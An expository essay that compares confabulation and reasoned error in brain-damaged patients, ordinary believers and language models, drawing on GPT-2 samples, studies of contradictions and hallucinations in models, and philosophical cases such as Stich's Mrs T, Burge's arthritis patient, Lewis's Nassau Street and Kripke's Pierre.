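# Consistency as a test of understanding: how reasoned error differs from confabulation in people and language models

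## Two kinds of consistency and two kinds of wrong answer

Someone who gives a wrong or strange answer may be faithfully reporting a mistaken belief, or may have had nothing to report and made something up. Listeners often want to know which, but they cannot observe this directly, so they usually compare the answer with the speaker's other answers and with common knowledge. Neurologists do this with patients whose memory has failed, developmental psychologists with young children, and computer scientists now with language models, which are programs that learn to continue a text by predicting its next word.

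Both comparisons are easy to try on a text from February 2019, when the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included some hand-picked samples. In one, GPT-2 continues a human-written opening about a scientist who finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes. In GPT-2's first sentence, the scientist names the animals after their "distinctive horn". In the next sentence, they are "four-horned" and new to science, and in the one after that, a mystery almost two centuries old is solved. Further down, the text traces the origin of unicorns to a meeting between a human and a unicorn, which would require unicorns to have existed before they originated.

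A reader can find these faults by comparing the text with itself, but finding others takes outside knowledge. The scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their horn, but Ovid was a Roman poet. In another sample from the same release, a human brain has a volume of about one and a half cubic centimetres, roughly that of a hazelnut. OpenAI admitted to "world modeling failures" of this sort and gave fires under water as an example. The unicorns themselves don't count against GPT-2, since a human put them in the opening and readers of fiction suspend only part of what they know. The line between the two kinds of fault is not sharp. In GPT-2's pastiche of Tolkien, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk within one sentence, and a reader has to know when dusk falls to see the contradiction.

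Someone who skims for style and key words is likely to miss all of this, because the unicorn story flows like a science press release. The problems appear only when a reader stops to ask what each sentence claims. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, started from the related finding that paid online readers could no longer reliably tell the writing of GPT-3, the next model in the series, from that of people. They trained such readers to go through single paragraphs of news text, mark each faulty stretch and explain the fault. Their scheme separates the two kinds of conflict. "Self-Contradiction" is for text that contradicts itself, "Encyclopedic" is for factual errors that the reader recognises (a Japanese prime minister named Justin Trudeau), and "Commonsense" is for violations of basic knowledge of the world (a dress made at the spa).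 Reading this closely, they marked over 41,000 stretches in 1,300 paragraphs, though some were false alarms. After rechecking a sample of the marks, the researchers estimated that 48% of those on GPT-3's cleanest text were real faults, compared with 9% of those on human news articles.

Commonsense and encyclopedic errors became rarer from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but the smallest version of GPT-2 contradicted itself less than most of the larger models. Dou and colleagues suggest that its text was too incoherent to make a point and then reverse it. If they are right, a lack of contradictions is weak evidence of understanding unless we know how much the speaker has claimed.

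Contradictions on the scale of the unicorn sample are now uncommon in the best models. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then had another model find contradictions and quote the evidence. The reasoning version of GPT-5 averaged about 0.11 detected contradictions per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.52, and several weaker models more than one. The automatic checker will have missed some. The count also combines conflicts within a story, such as a patient's file giving the name Michael Johnson and his identity card giving Robert Wilson, with conflicts with history, such as a lady in Victorian London taking out her iPhone.

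### Agreement with oneself and with the world

Internal consistency is agreement among a speaker's own statements. Two statements conflict, strictly speaking, when they cannot both be true. Conflicts can arise at three levels:

- within one answer, as with the unicorns' horns;
- across related questions, as when somebody says that Anna is older than Ben and Ben older than Carl, and then that Carl is older than Anna;
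- across repeats of the same question, as when a witness puts the car at the corner on Monday and outside the bank on Thursday.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. Someone who has learned a sentence by heart can repeat it any number of times, but the repetition tells a listener almost nothing about whether the speaker could use it, and related questions are harder to prepare for.

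World-knowledge consistency is agreement between an answer and what the speaker, or any ordinary adult, knows about the world. If an answer conflicts with what the speaker herself knows, something went wrong as she produced the answer, but if it conflicts only with what other people know, she may never have learned the relevant fact. This consistency is weaker than truth, because a wrong figure for the population of a small town will agree with everything most adults know.

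A reasoned error is a wrong answer that follows from a stable belief or rule, which the speaker would also apply to related questions. A man who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will say the same next week. Because of that belief, he will also say that the Australian parliament sits in Sydney, and he would look for the foreign embassies there.

A speaker confabulates when she answers a question without intending to deceive and without any memory, perception or rule that bears on it. The man who said Sydney also lacked the knowledge he claimed, since nobody can know a falsehood, but he had some such basis for his answer. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on confabulation, Hirstein (2009) gives the example of a former office worker who retired twenty years ago but says he spent yesterday on the year-end inventory.

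### Why a confabulation need not be false

German neurologists introduced the word "confabulation" to medicine in the early 1900s to describe the false memory reports of patients with what doctors now call Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory loss that often follows years of heavy drinking. By the traditional definition, a confabulation is false, is a report, and concerns a memory. Hirstein finds problems with all three criteria. For example, some researchers have applied the word to patients who pointed or drew instead of reporting anything in words, and many confabulations aren't based on an actual memory.

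Hirstein's objection to making falsity part of the definition of confabulation is the most relevant to consistency. A doctor asks a Korsakoff patient what day of the week it is, and the patient correctly says Tuesday. He got the day wrong the previous four times, and there is good reason to think that he confabulates in general. Hirstein holds that one may still want to call this answer a confabulation. If falsity were required, a patient who said "Tuesday" every day would count as confabulating on every day except Tuesday, even though nothing about him had changed.

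The philosophical paper *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that the same confabulatory process can produce an accurate or an inaccurate result. Older definitions, such as Talland's "false verbal statement about facts", instead require a confabulation to be false.

Hirstein defines confabulation by the quality of the speaker's grounds instead of the falsity of the claim. On his definition, a person confabulates when she makes a claim, believes it and is confident of it, but her thought is ill-grounded and she does not know this but should. "Should" means that she would not have made the claim if her brain's checking processes had been working properly. A looser definition, "honest lying", is too broad because it includes every sincere mistake.

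*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues against definitions of Hirstein's type and raises a difficulty that also affects reasoned error. A minority of philosophers hold that no belief can be both justified and false. If they are right, every false memory is unjustified, so poor grounds can't distinguish confabulation from an honest mistake. Distinguishing them by their grounds requires the more common view that a person can have good grounds and still be wrong.

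Even on the more common view, poor grounds alone do not make an answer a confabulation. The man who answered Sydney may be relying only on pictures of the opera house. His error is still reasoned because he held the belief before anyone asked and it governs his other answers. People without brain damage also confabulate. *Stranger than Fiction* describes an everyday form that is far more widespread than the clinical one, though researchers disagree about which defects all its instances share.

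### The same word in research on language models

Computer scientists have borrowed the word "confabulation" and use it in at least three ways, two of which can conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details of the run. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for confident wrong answers that no rewording of the question and no change of settings will correct. If some rewording does bring out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". When a model answers the same question rightly on some runs and wrongly on others, its wrong answers are confabulations by the first definition, but Kim and colleagues would call them semantic illusions. They point out that their label is provisional, because a confabulation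 becomes a semantic illusion once someone finds a wording that works.

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" to mean fluent, plausible scientific text that is factually wrong. The researchers made their examples by having a model insert errors into good answers from an internet forum, for instance by replacing DNA with RNA. Their term therefore describes the finished text, regardless of how a speaker might have arrived at it. They also report two terms, "factuality" and "faithfulness", that resemble the two kinds of consistency but differ from them. Factuality is agreement with the facts, whether or not ordinary people know them. Faithfulness is agreement with a source document, whereas internal consistency is agreement with the speaker's own statements.

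Researchers don't agree on the meaning of the more common term "hallucination" either. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with that word in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

The sense of "confabulation" that applies best to both patients and language models is the one about missing knowledge, which doesn't specify whether the answer is stable or true. Hirstein's conditions about belief and confidence are harder to apply to models, because it is disputed whether a language model believes anything. For models, and often for people, the evidence is the answers themselves, which an observer can sort by whether they are true and whether they agree with the speaker's other statements.

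| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **It agrees with the speaker's other answers** | A commuter says every time that the last train leaves at 11.40, and it does. | A man says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that its parliament sits there. |
| **It conflicts with the speaker's other answers** | A pupil asked for seven times eight says 54, then 58, then 56. The last answer is right. | A passer-by sends a tourist left to the station and, ten minutes later, right. The station is straight ahead. |

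The pupil and the passer-by may know that they are guessing. If they don't, they are confabulating, and the pupil's 56 is the same kind of answer as the patient's Tuesday. The table doesn't separate answers by cause, so a confabulator who sticks to one false story is in the same cell as the man who said Sydney.

### What a meaningful answer could be

People who doubt that an inconsistent speaker's answers are meaningful may be questioning different things. The first is whether the sentence has a meaning. "Four-horned unicorns" does, since a reader has to understand the phrase to see what is wrong with it. The second is whether the answer expresses something the speaker believes. The third is whether the answer is evidence about the world, so that hearing it should change what a listener expects to find there.

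An answer can be meaningful in one of these senses but not in another. "Sydney" expresses the man's belief but is bad evidence about the capital of Australia. A clerk who reads out a timetable in a language she doesn't understand gives good evidence about the trains without expressing any belief about them. The patient's "Tuesday" makes sense as a sentence, and he may well believe it, but it is poor evidence of what day it is.

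Arguments about whether meaningful answers need consistency depend on two terms from logic. A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if the thing always occurs when the condition holds. Fuel is necessary for a petrol engine to run but not sufficient, because the battery may be flat. Being born in Paris is sufficient for being born in France but not necessary. A single counterexample refutes either kind of claim, which is why one patient or one odd sentence can matter so much in these arguments.

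Three claims are in dispute:

1. Internal consistency is necessary for a meaningful answer.
2. World-knowledge consistency is necessary for a meaningful answer.
3. Violations of the two kinds of consistency tell confabulation from reasoned error.

If "meaningful" means only that a sentence has a meaning, the unicorn sample already refutes claims 1 and 2. The versions worth testing take "meaningful" to mean either that the speaker believes the sentence or that the sentence is evidence about the world. A speaker who contradicts himself but plainly believes what he is saying would refute the belief version of claim 1. An inconsistent speaker from whose answers a listener can still learn something about the world would refute the evidence version. Claim 2 has the same two versions. Its belief version looks doubtful if it covers answers that conflict with what other people know, because the man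 who answers "Sydney" believes what he says. It is more plausible for answers that conflict with what the speaker himself knows.

Consistency is not sufficient for belief. A novelist can keep a thousand statements about a village consistent with one another, and with everything her readers know about village life, without believing that the village exists.

Claim 3 predicts that a reasoned error should conflict with the facts but agree with the speaker's other answers, while a confabulator's answers should change when someone repeats the question or asks a related one. A confabulator whose story stays consistent under questioning would count against this prediction, as would a sincere believer whose settled beliefs contradict one another.

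## Mrs T, who said McKinley was assassinated but not whether he was dead

When the American philosopher Stephen Stich was a child, his family employed a woman he calls Mrs T. She had followed politics since her youth, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her deeply. In her sixties she often told the story and explained how the killing had affected politics. In her seventies her memory began to fail, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as who had won a Senate race or where she had left her knitting. Later she could not tell the Senate from the House or say how long a president serves. In the end she no longer knew what a president does or who George Washington was.

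*Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of Stich's book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), gives a slightly idealised version of a conversation he had with Mrs T a few weeks before her death. Stich asked what had happened to McKinley, and she said that he was assassinated. She did not know where McKinley was now. When Stich asked whether he was alive or dead, she asked who he meant, and then said that she didn't remember. She could not say what an assassination is or whether an assassinated person dies, though she used to know. She had forgotten what dying is and could not tell Stich whether she had died herself, but she still remembered that McKinley was assassinated.

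Her answer does well on both kinds of consistency. It is true, any adult who knows American history would agree with it, and she gives it every time. She never contradicts it, because she has lost almost every other belief that could conflict with it. Unlike Hirstein's retired office worker, she isn't inventing anything. She admits when she has forgotten something, and her sentence about McKinley comes from something she learned. Her answer is even good evidence, since, like the clerk with the foreign timetable, she could inform a listener who had never heard of McKinley. But most people doubt that Mrs T still believes McKinley was assassinated.

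### Why she seems to have lost the belief

The argument that she has lost it is short:

1. Mrs T has no idea what an assassination is and no grasp of the difference between life and death.
2. Nobody can believe that McKinley was assassinated without some idea of what an assassination is and some grasp of that difference.
3. So Mrs T does not believe that McKinley was assassinated, even though she says so sincerely.

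Mrs T's failure to define "assassination" is weak evidence that she had no idea what one is, since few people can define "chair" even though everyone can recognise one. Her failure to say whether McKinley was alive is stronger evidence, because Stich's question required no definition, only a simple inference from what she had just said. Her behaviour might still have shown some understanding. For example, a dead bird on the path might have upset her, but Stich doesn't describe how she acted around death.

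Stich argues that, on the ordinary concept of belief, a person can't believe that McKinley was assassinated without some idea of what an assassination is. He supports this with an informal poll, in which nearly everyone thought it clear that Mrs T no longer had the belief. But he is reluctant to rest his case on such intuitions, because people's judgements about what somebody believes shift with how the question is framed.

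Stich used the case to argue against the theory that a belief is something like a sentence stored in the head, whose identity depends on what it would do in combination with other mental states, whether or not the person has those states now. He pictures the stored sentences on a tiny screen. Mrs T's illness has wiped nearly everything from the screen except "McKinley was assassinated", but if somebody restored the rest, that sentence would again lead her to conclude that McKinley is dead. The theory therefore implies that she still has the belief. Stich concludes that the theory does not match the ordinary concept, in which a person's belief also depends on the other beliefs she actually has, a dependence philosophers call holism.

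In the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich shows how easily the verdict can change. Late in her illness, Mrs T sees her husband strapped into a chair and screaming from what she takes to be electric shocks. Somebody tells her that she can stop them by pushing the red button if McKinley was assassinated, or the green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it almost impossible not to say that she pushed it because she believed McKinley was assassinated. But the example proves less than it seems to, because she could pick the right button by matching the sentence she hears with the one she remembers, without understanding either.

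Stich explains the change of verdict with his own theory, in which saying what someone believes means comparing her state of mind with the one we would express in the same words. The comparison may depend on the effects of the two states, the beliefs that surround them or what they refer to, and the context settles which of these matters most. Mrs T seems to have the belief in the button case because the effects matter most there and hers are normal, but not in the conversation, where the surrounding beliefs matter most and she has lost them.

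On this account, belief comes in degrees because similarity does, so there was no particular day on which Mrs T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. A child who has picked up the sentence "E = mc²" also believes it only to a degree. Quiz producers looking for a question she can't answer would say she knows it, because she would give the right answer. If she had to solve a problem with it, most people would say she doesn't know it.

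### Davidson on charity and error

The best-known general theory behind the argument is by another American philosopher, Donald Davidson. In his essay *Radical Interpretation*, he asked how somebody could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and when, but she needs to know his beliefs to work out what the sentences mean, and she can't learn his beliefs without understanding the sentences. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* how the "principle of charity" solves this problem. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, and with that assumption fixed she can work out the meanings.

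An interpreter can be charitable and still conclude that a speaker is mistaken. Suppose a ketch sails past and a companion calls it a handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one is in a different position.) He may have misjudged where the mast stands. But if he has good eyes and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he is right about the boat and uses the word "yawl" differently. An interpreter always has to choose in this way between attributing a false belief and attributing an unfamiliar meaning, and she can do so only if she assumes that most of what the speaker says is true and has its familiar meaning.

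The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. An interpreter following the first assumes that a speaker's beliefs fit together logically, and one following the second assumes that the speaker is usually right about what is in plain view. These principles are close to internal consistency and world-knowledge consistency. Davidson therefore holds that a speaker must be mostly consistent in both ways to have beliefs, so a single contradiction or absurd answer doesn't show that the speaker believes nothing.

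In his essay collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) uses an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm to explain why a mistake depends on many true beliefs. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, and the dog barks up into the oak. Malcolm found it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in view, but Davidson can make little sense of asking whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in view. He says that to think of something as a tree at all, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. Without such beliefs, the dog's mistake would not be about a tree.

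The same reasoning applies to true beliefs, and so to Mrs T. In Davidson's view, having one belief requires having many others, and she has lost the ones that would make her sentence express a belief about an assassination. He adds that there is no fixed list of required beliefs. Someone can have beliefs about trees without believing that trees burn, as long as they believe enough other things of that kind.

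Davidson went on to conclude that nobody can be mistaken about most things, which is the claim critics have resisted most. An interpreter who shares a speaker's errors would count them as truths, so the two might agree perfectly and still be wrong. McGinn objects in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if Davidson were right, sceptical worries about whether there is an external world would not even arise, which McGinn finds absurd. A follower of Davidson could answer that these worries arise only because people misunderstand what belief is.

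Stich raises a different difficulty. We can imagine a row of people, each with beliefs slightly different from her neighbour's, with ourselves at one end and somebody whose beliefs we could not translate at the other. That last person might cope with the world better than we do, and it would be parochial to deny that she has any beliefs. At most, then, charity limits what we can identify as a belief, and there may be beliefs beyond that limit. But as far as anyone can tell from her answers, Mrs T hasn't replaced her old beliefs about death with strange ones that we fail to understand, and she herself says that she has forgotten.

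### Getting the definition wrong

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who lacks the belief in the definition of "arthritis", which would be the obvious candidate if understanding the word required any particular belief. He has many ordinary and mostly true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that it comes in several kinds, and that it is better than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is specifically an inflammation of the joints, as he could have read in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

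We would naturally say that the patient had a false belief about arthritis. He was afraid he had it in his thigh and took that fear to a doctor, even though "arthritis in the thigh" is close to a contradiction in terms by the dictionary definition. When corrected, he accepted that he had been wrong about the disease he was talking about all along, rather than replying that he meant something else. His reaction fits badly with the kind of charitable interpretation used for the yawl, on which he used "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments and was right in his own sense of the word.

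Burge uses the case to argue that what a person believes depends partly on the people around him. He imagines the patient living the same life, with the same pains, words and physical history, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments as well. There the patient's sentence would not be a mistake, and Burge holds that he would have no beliefs about arthritis, because neither he nor anyone he learned the word from would have a word that means arthritis. His beliefs would differ even though nothing inside him had changed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Tyler Burge (1946—)* calls the general thesis anti-individualism.

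Not everyone shares this reaction. Hewson collected evidence on when people count two beliefs as the same and found that ordinary judgement favours a narrow account of belief, on which, roughly, facts outside the person make no difference to what they believe. Stich thought ordinary judgement favoured a broad account. Hewson's finding would cast doubt on Burge's comparison of the two communities, though a person could reject the comparison and still think that the patient was mistaken about arthritis.

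Living among people who understand a word is also not enough to give someone a belief. Mrs T lived among people who knew what "assassinated" means, and this did not restore her belief. Stich counts himself as believing that wallabies are marsupials, although he can't distinguish a wallaby from other animals shaped vaguely like kangaroos. Other speakers' knowledge can make up for what he doesn't know because he knows roughly what sort of thing he is talking about. The arthritis patient knows far more than that, while Mrs T would have no related knowledge to connect a correction to.

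### Contradicting what everyone knows

A speaker can also reject common knowledge and still understand the subject. In 1632 Galileo argued in print that the earth moves, when most of his readers assumed it stood still. He anticipated their objection that if the earth turned, a stone dropped from a tower should land some way behind it. He answered that the stone already shares the tower's motion, as a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast. Galileo was right, but he would have believed it even if he had been wrong.

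He did share many beliefs with his opponents, including beliefs about what stones, towers and ships are. His case is therefore compatible with Davidson's theory and refutes only the stricter demand that each answer agree with what people generally accept. Bishop Berkeley, who held that tables and chairs are made of ideas, is a harder case. Stich observes that many students suspect Berkeley was mad when they first hear this, but most change their minds after a good course on his arguments. They may still disagree with him, but they have learned which of their objections he foresaw and how his other beliefs fit the strange one.

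Someone can believe that McKinley was assassinated without believing that he is dead. A member of a sect might believe that an assassin killed McKinley in 1901, that he rose again, and that he now lives in Ohio. She would say both that he was assassinated and that he is alive. Her answers are further from common knowledge than anything Mrs T said, but it would be strange to doubt that she believes them. She knows that assassinated people normally stay dead, and she can explain why she thinks McKinley is an exception.

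### Noticing a conflict

The sect member, Galileo and the arthritis patient each reject something that other people take for granted, and each can see this once somebody brings it up. Mrs T rejects nothing, but she can't connect her sentence with anything else. This suggests that to believe something, a speaker need not agree with the background knowledge that bears on it, but she must be able to connect her answer with that knowledge and notice when the two conflict.

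Drawing conclusions from a sentence takes both related beliefs and the ability to reason from them, and a person can lose either. Stich describes a series of imaginary men, all called Dave, who keep their stored beliefs but get worse and worse at making inferences. One of the later Daves still agrees that if it's raining he should take his umbrella, but when he learns that it's raining, he doesn't conclude that he should take it. Stich is strongly inclined to say that this man no longer believes the sentence about the umbrella. Dave still has the kind of related beliefs that Mrs T has lost, but he can't reason from them as she could. Neither of them can draw the usual conclusions from the sentence they agree with, which is probably why people hesitate to call it a belief.

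Noticing conflict matters for a similar reason. Stich argues that if somebody lost all ability to detect and remove contradictions, we would become reluctant to say what she believed about anything, including the absurd things she said. He mentions a man in the clinical literature who insisted that he was Jesus Christ and also a heap of dung. The man is hard to describe in the ordinary vocabulary of belief, because if he sees no difficulty in holding both beliefs, it becomes unclear what either of them amounts to.

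The requirement must not be too strict, because sane people hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing, especially when the beliefs never come up on the same occasion. The test is whether the speaker can see the problem when somebody puts the statements side by side. Her response, which may be called repair, may be to revise one of the statements, explain the conflict away, cling to both statements or give in to the questioner. The arthritis patient revised a statement, and Galileo explained the conflict away. Giving in is the least informative response, because a person who understands nothing can still agree with a doctor.

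Even a correct definition of "assassination" would not have shown that Mrs T understood the word. She could have recited the dictionary entry word for word and still been unable to tell from it that McKinley was dead. The same doubt arises about language models that define a concept correctly but then fail to apply it.

The requirement doesn't specify how many connections are enough for belief. Stich would probably say that it is a matter of degree. This vagueness matters little to a listener in clear cases, since one or two follow-up questions were enough to expose Mrs T's difficulty, and one correction showed that the arthritis patient knew what he was talking about.

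### Who would reject even this

Davidson would think the requirement too weak. He argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that thought and language depend on each other, and later claimed that a thinker must have the concept of objective truth, which only creatures that communicate with others can acquire. On that view, no dog has beliefs. Under the weaker requirement, Malcolm's dog could count as having beliefs if noticing a conflict doesn't take words. If the cat appears in the maple, the dog will presumably leave the oak, which looks like revising a belief. Davidson would reply that the dog has changed its behaviour without recognising that it had been wrong.

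Atomist philosophers would reject the requirement as too strong, because they hold that a concept's content does not depend on its connections with other concepts. The American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in *Holism* (1992) that the standard arguments for holism fail, and Fodor defended an atomist alternative. He held that a thought is about dogs because there is a lawlike link between that kind of thought and dogs. On his view, the thinker's other beliefs about dogs may help to maintain the link, but they are not part of the thought's meaning.

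Atomists have a serious objection to strong holism. If the content of each belief depended on all the others, two people who disagreed about anything could never share a belief, and Mrs T's belief about McKinley would have changed when she forgot something unrelated. Stich avoids this result by speaking of similar beliefs instead of identical ones. The requirement about noticing conflict also avoids it, because meeting it takes some connections between beliefs, but no particular set. Atomists will still object, because they hold that a belief's content doesn't depend on any connections to other beliefs.

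An atomist could explain Mrs T's case in two ways. If the link between her word "assassinated" and assassinations has survived, she may still have the concept and the belief but no longer be able to use them. If the link has gone with the rest of her memory, she has lost the belief, though not because she lost the beliefs around it. We can't tell from her answers which of these happened.

The atomist can add that connecting and noticing are only ways of finding out what someone believes, not part of believing it. This distinction is fair, and the case of Mrs T can't refute it, since people might hesitate to credit her with the belief because they lack evidence for it. But a listener who can't look inside the speaker's head needs that evidence either way, so atomists can still accept the follow-up questions as a test.

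## Three beliefs about Nassau Street that cannot all be true

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the American philosopher David Lewis described a mistake he had made about Princeton, where he taught. He used to believe that Nassau Street runs roughly east to west, that the railroad near it runs roughly north to south, and that the two are roughly parallel. He allowed each belief a margin of 20 degrees, but they still can't all be true. If the street and the railroad were each turned 20 degrees towards the other, they would still be 50 degrees apart, which is more than the 20 degrees he allowed for parallel.

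Lewis clearly had beliefs about Nassau Street even though they contradicted each other, so his case refutes the strictest version of the claim that a speaker must be internally consistent to believe what he says. By the ordinary rules of logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so it is less obvious why this one did so little harm to the rest of his thinking.

### How a contradiction proves that the moon is made of cheese

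Classical logic, the system in most textbooks, lets any sentence at all follow from a contradiction. Suppose somebody accepts both that the street runs east-west and that it doesn't. A short proof then shows that the moon is made of cheese:

1. The street runs east-west.
2. So either the street runs east-west or the moon is made of cheese, because an "either-or" sentence is true if one half of it is.
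3. The street does not run east-west.
4. So the moon is made of cheese, because that is the only half left.

The same proof works with any other sentence in place of the one about the moon. Lewis's beliefs contain the contradiction it needs, since the first two imply that the street and the railroad are not parallel and the third is that they are. If he had believed everything that followed from his beliefs, he would have believed both that the moon is made of cheese and that it isn't, and asking him about anything would have been pointless.

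Some logicians blame the rules, because they think a few sentences are both true and false. "This sentence is false" is a common example. For such a sentence, steps 1 to 3 would all be true, but step 4 could be only false. Lewis replied that no sentence could be both. He admitted that he couldn't defend this against people who questioned everything he might appeal to, and he declined to try.

### Beliefs in separate fragments

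Lewis's explanation is that his beliefs were stored or used in separate groups, which he called fragments. He used different fragments in different situations and never used them all at once. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railroad's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent by itself.

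Lewis says he believed a sentence if it was true according to at least one fragment. By that rule he believed each of the three sentences but not the sentence that joins them with "and", because no fragment contained all three. He was inclined to think that classical logic holds without restriction inside each fragment. Only steps that combine premises from different fragments can go wrong, and these include even the step from "A" and "B" to "A and B". The proof about the moon cannot start, because it needs a sentence and its denial in the same fragment.

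As soon as the fragments came together, Lewis changed his mind. He now thought that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest, so he gave up two of his beliefs and kept the third.

*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) defends the approach for a wider range of cases, in which people have information that guides some of their behaviour but isn't available for every purpose. For instance, someone may be able to type a password but not say it aloud. Egan also lists problems the approach has yet to solve, including how to judge whether a fragmented believer is rational.

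Saying that Lewis failed to combine his beliefs because they were in different fragments may just restate that he failed to combine them, unless the theory specifies in advance which situations call up which fragment. If questions about trains reliably brought out one set of answers and questions about shops on Nassau Street another, knowing the fragments would help predict his answers in a way that a list of his beliefs would not.

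### An author who expects to be wrong

Lewis had made a mistake, but *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author whose beliefs are inconsistent because he has learned from experience. He believes every statement in his new book. But readers found errors in his earlier books, so he also believes, and says in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. He knows that these beliefs can't all be true.

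Some invented numbers show how reasonable he is. Suppose that the book makes 300 claims, that each is 99% likely to be true, and that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the others. The chance that the first two are both true is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The author should expect about three errors, and his preface is about 95% likely to be right. (The independence matters. If the claims stood or fell together, perhaps because they all came from one archive, the chance that all were true could be as high as 99%.)

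Fragmentation can't explain this case, because the author has all the inconsistent beliefs in mind at once. Makinson tentatively suggests that each belief is rational but the set is not. He notes the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that the author would have to change his beliefs to make the set rational. It is hard to see which ones the author should change. He has good evidence for every claim in the book, and deleting the sentence in the preface would remove a statement that is probably true without correcting any errors.

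The author's position looks better if belief comes in degrees. Someone can consistently be 99% sure of each claim and only 5% sure that all of them are true. The conflict arises when the author turns these degrees of belief into plain statements, as authors have to.

His book is also good evidence about its subject. A reader who looks up a single claim has a 99% chance of learning something true, even though the book and its preface contradict each other. So listeners can learn from a speaker who admits to being inconsistent.

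### A Frenchman in London

In *A Puzzle about Belief*, Saul Kripke (1979) describes a man who contradicts himself without any failure of logic or attention. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a famous city called Londres and accepts the sentence "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating from French, and accepts the sentence "London is not pretty". He still accepts the French sentence, because he assumes that Londres is a different city.

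Two harmless-looking principles lead from this story to a contradiction. First, a person who understands a sentence and sincerely accepts it after thinking about it believes what it expresses. Second, a good translation of a true sentence is also true. Together, they imply that Pierre believes London is pretty, because he accepts the French sentence, and that he believes London is not pretty, because he accepts the English one.

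It is hard to deny that Pierre holds each of these beliefs. Everyone would have said he held the first before he left France, and he hasn't changed his mind about anything he learned there. His neighbours believe what they say about London, and he now uses the name exactly as they do. Kripke notes that the facts about Pierre, such as which sentences he accepts, are not puzzling in themselves, and that the puzzle arises only when we try to say what he believes about London.

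Some philosophers would answer that the two names stand for two ways of thinking of the city, so Pierre's beliefs don't conflict. Kripke was sympathetic to an older view, on which a name simply refers to its bearer, so both beliefs are about the same city and one must be false. Either way, Pierre can't find the error by thinking harder, because he doesn't know that the two names refer to the same city.

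The test that worked for Mrs T and the arthritis patient was to put a speaker's statements side by side and see whether he notices the conflict. Pierre is a problem for this test. If somebody read him both of his sentences, he would say that they are about different cities. If they then told him that Londres is London, he would presumably revise one of them at once. The test is fair only if the speaker knows the facts that make the statements conflict.

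### Why nobody can check everything

Even a careful thinker cannot remove all the inconsistencies that logic alone can reveal. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988) calculated the size of the task using truth tables, which list every combination of true and false for the basic statements from which a person's beliefs are built. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line of the table makes all of them true. Two statements need four lines, three need eight, and *n* statements need 2ⁿ.

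Cherniak imagines an ideal computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, roughly 3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. In 20 billion years, which he takes to be the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. It could not finish the table for 138 independent statements, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines. He roughly estimates that an adult's mind holds more than two million facts, concepts, memories and goals.

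A truth table is the crudest way to check whether beliefs are consistent, and good programs can often handle much larger problems by skipping most of the lines. But the problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for many other notoriously hard problems. The logician Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no general method exists for statements that use "all" and "some".

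Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981) asks how consistent a person must be to have beliefs at all. He complains that philosophers, Davidson among them, tend to write as if the answer were "perfectly". He starts from the fact that we attribute beliefs to people in order to predict what they will do. In one of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", because he expects his opponent to run to the photograph she has hidden. He can expect this only because he assumes she has certain beliefs about fire and wants to save the photograph. If she could hold any number of contradictory beliefs, she might just as well act on the opposite of each one, and Holmes could predict nothing. If having beliefs required perfect consistency, no human being would have any, and he could again predict nothing. Cherniak therefore proposes a minimal consistency condition,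 which says that a believer would eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arose in her beliefs.

He adds that a sensible person wouldn't even try to find them all, because she has more urgent things to do.

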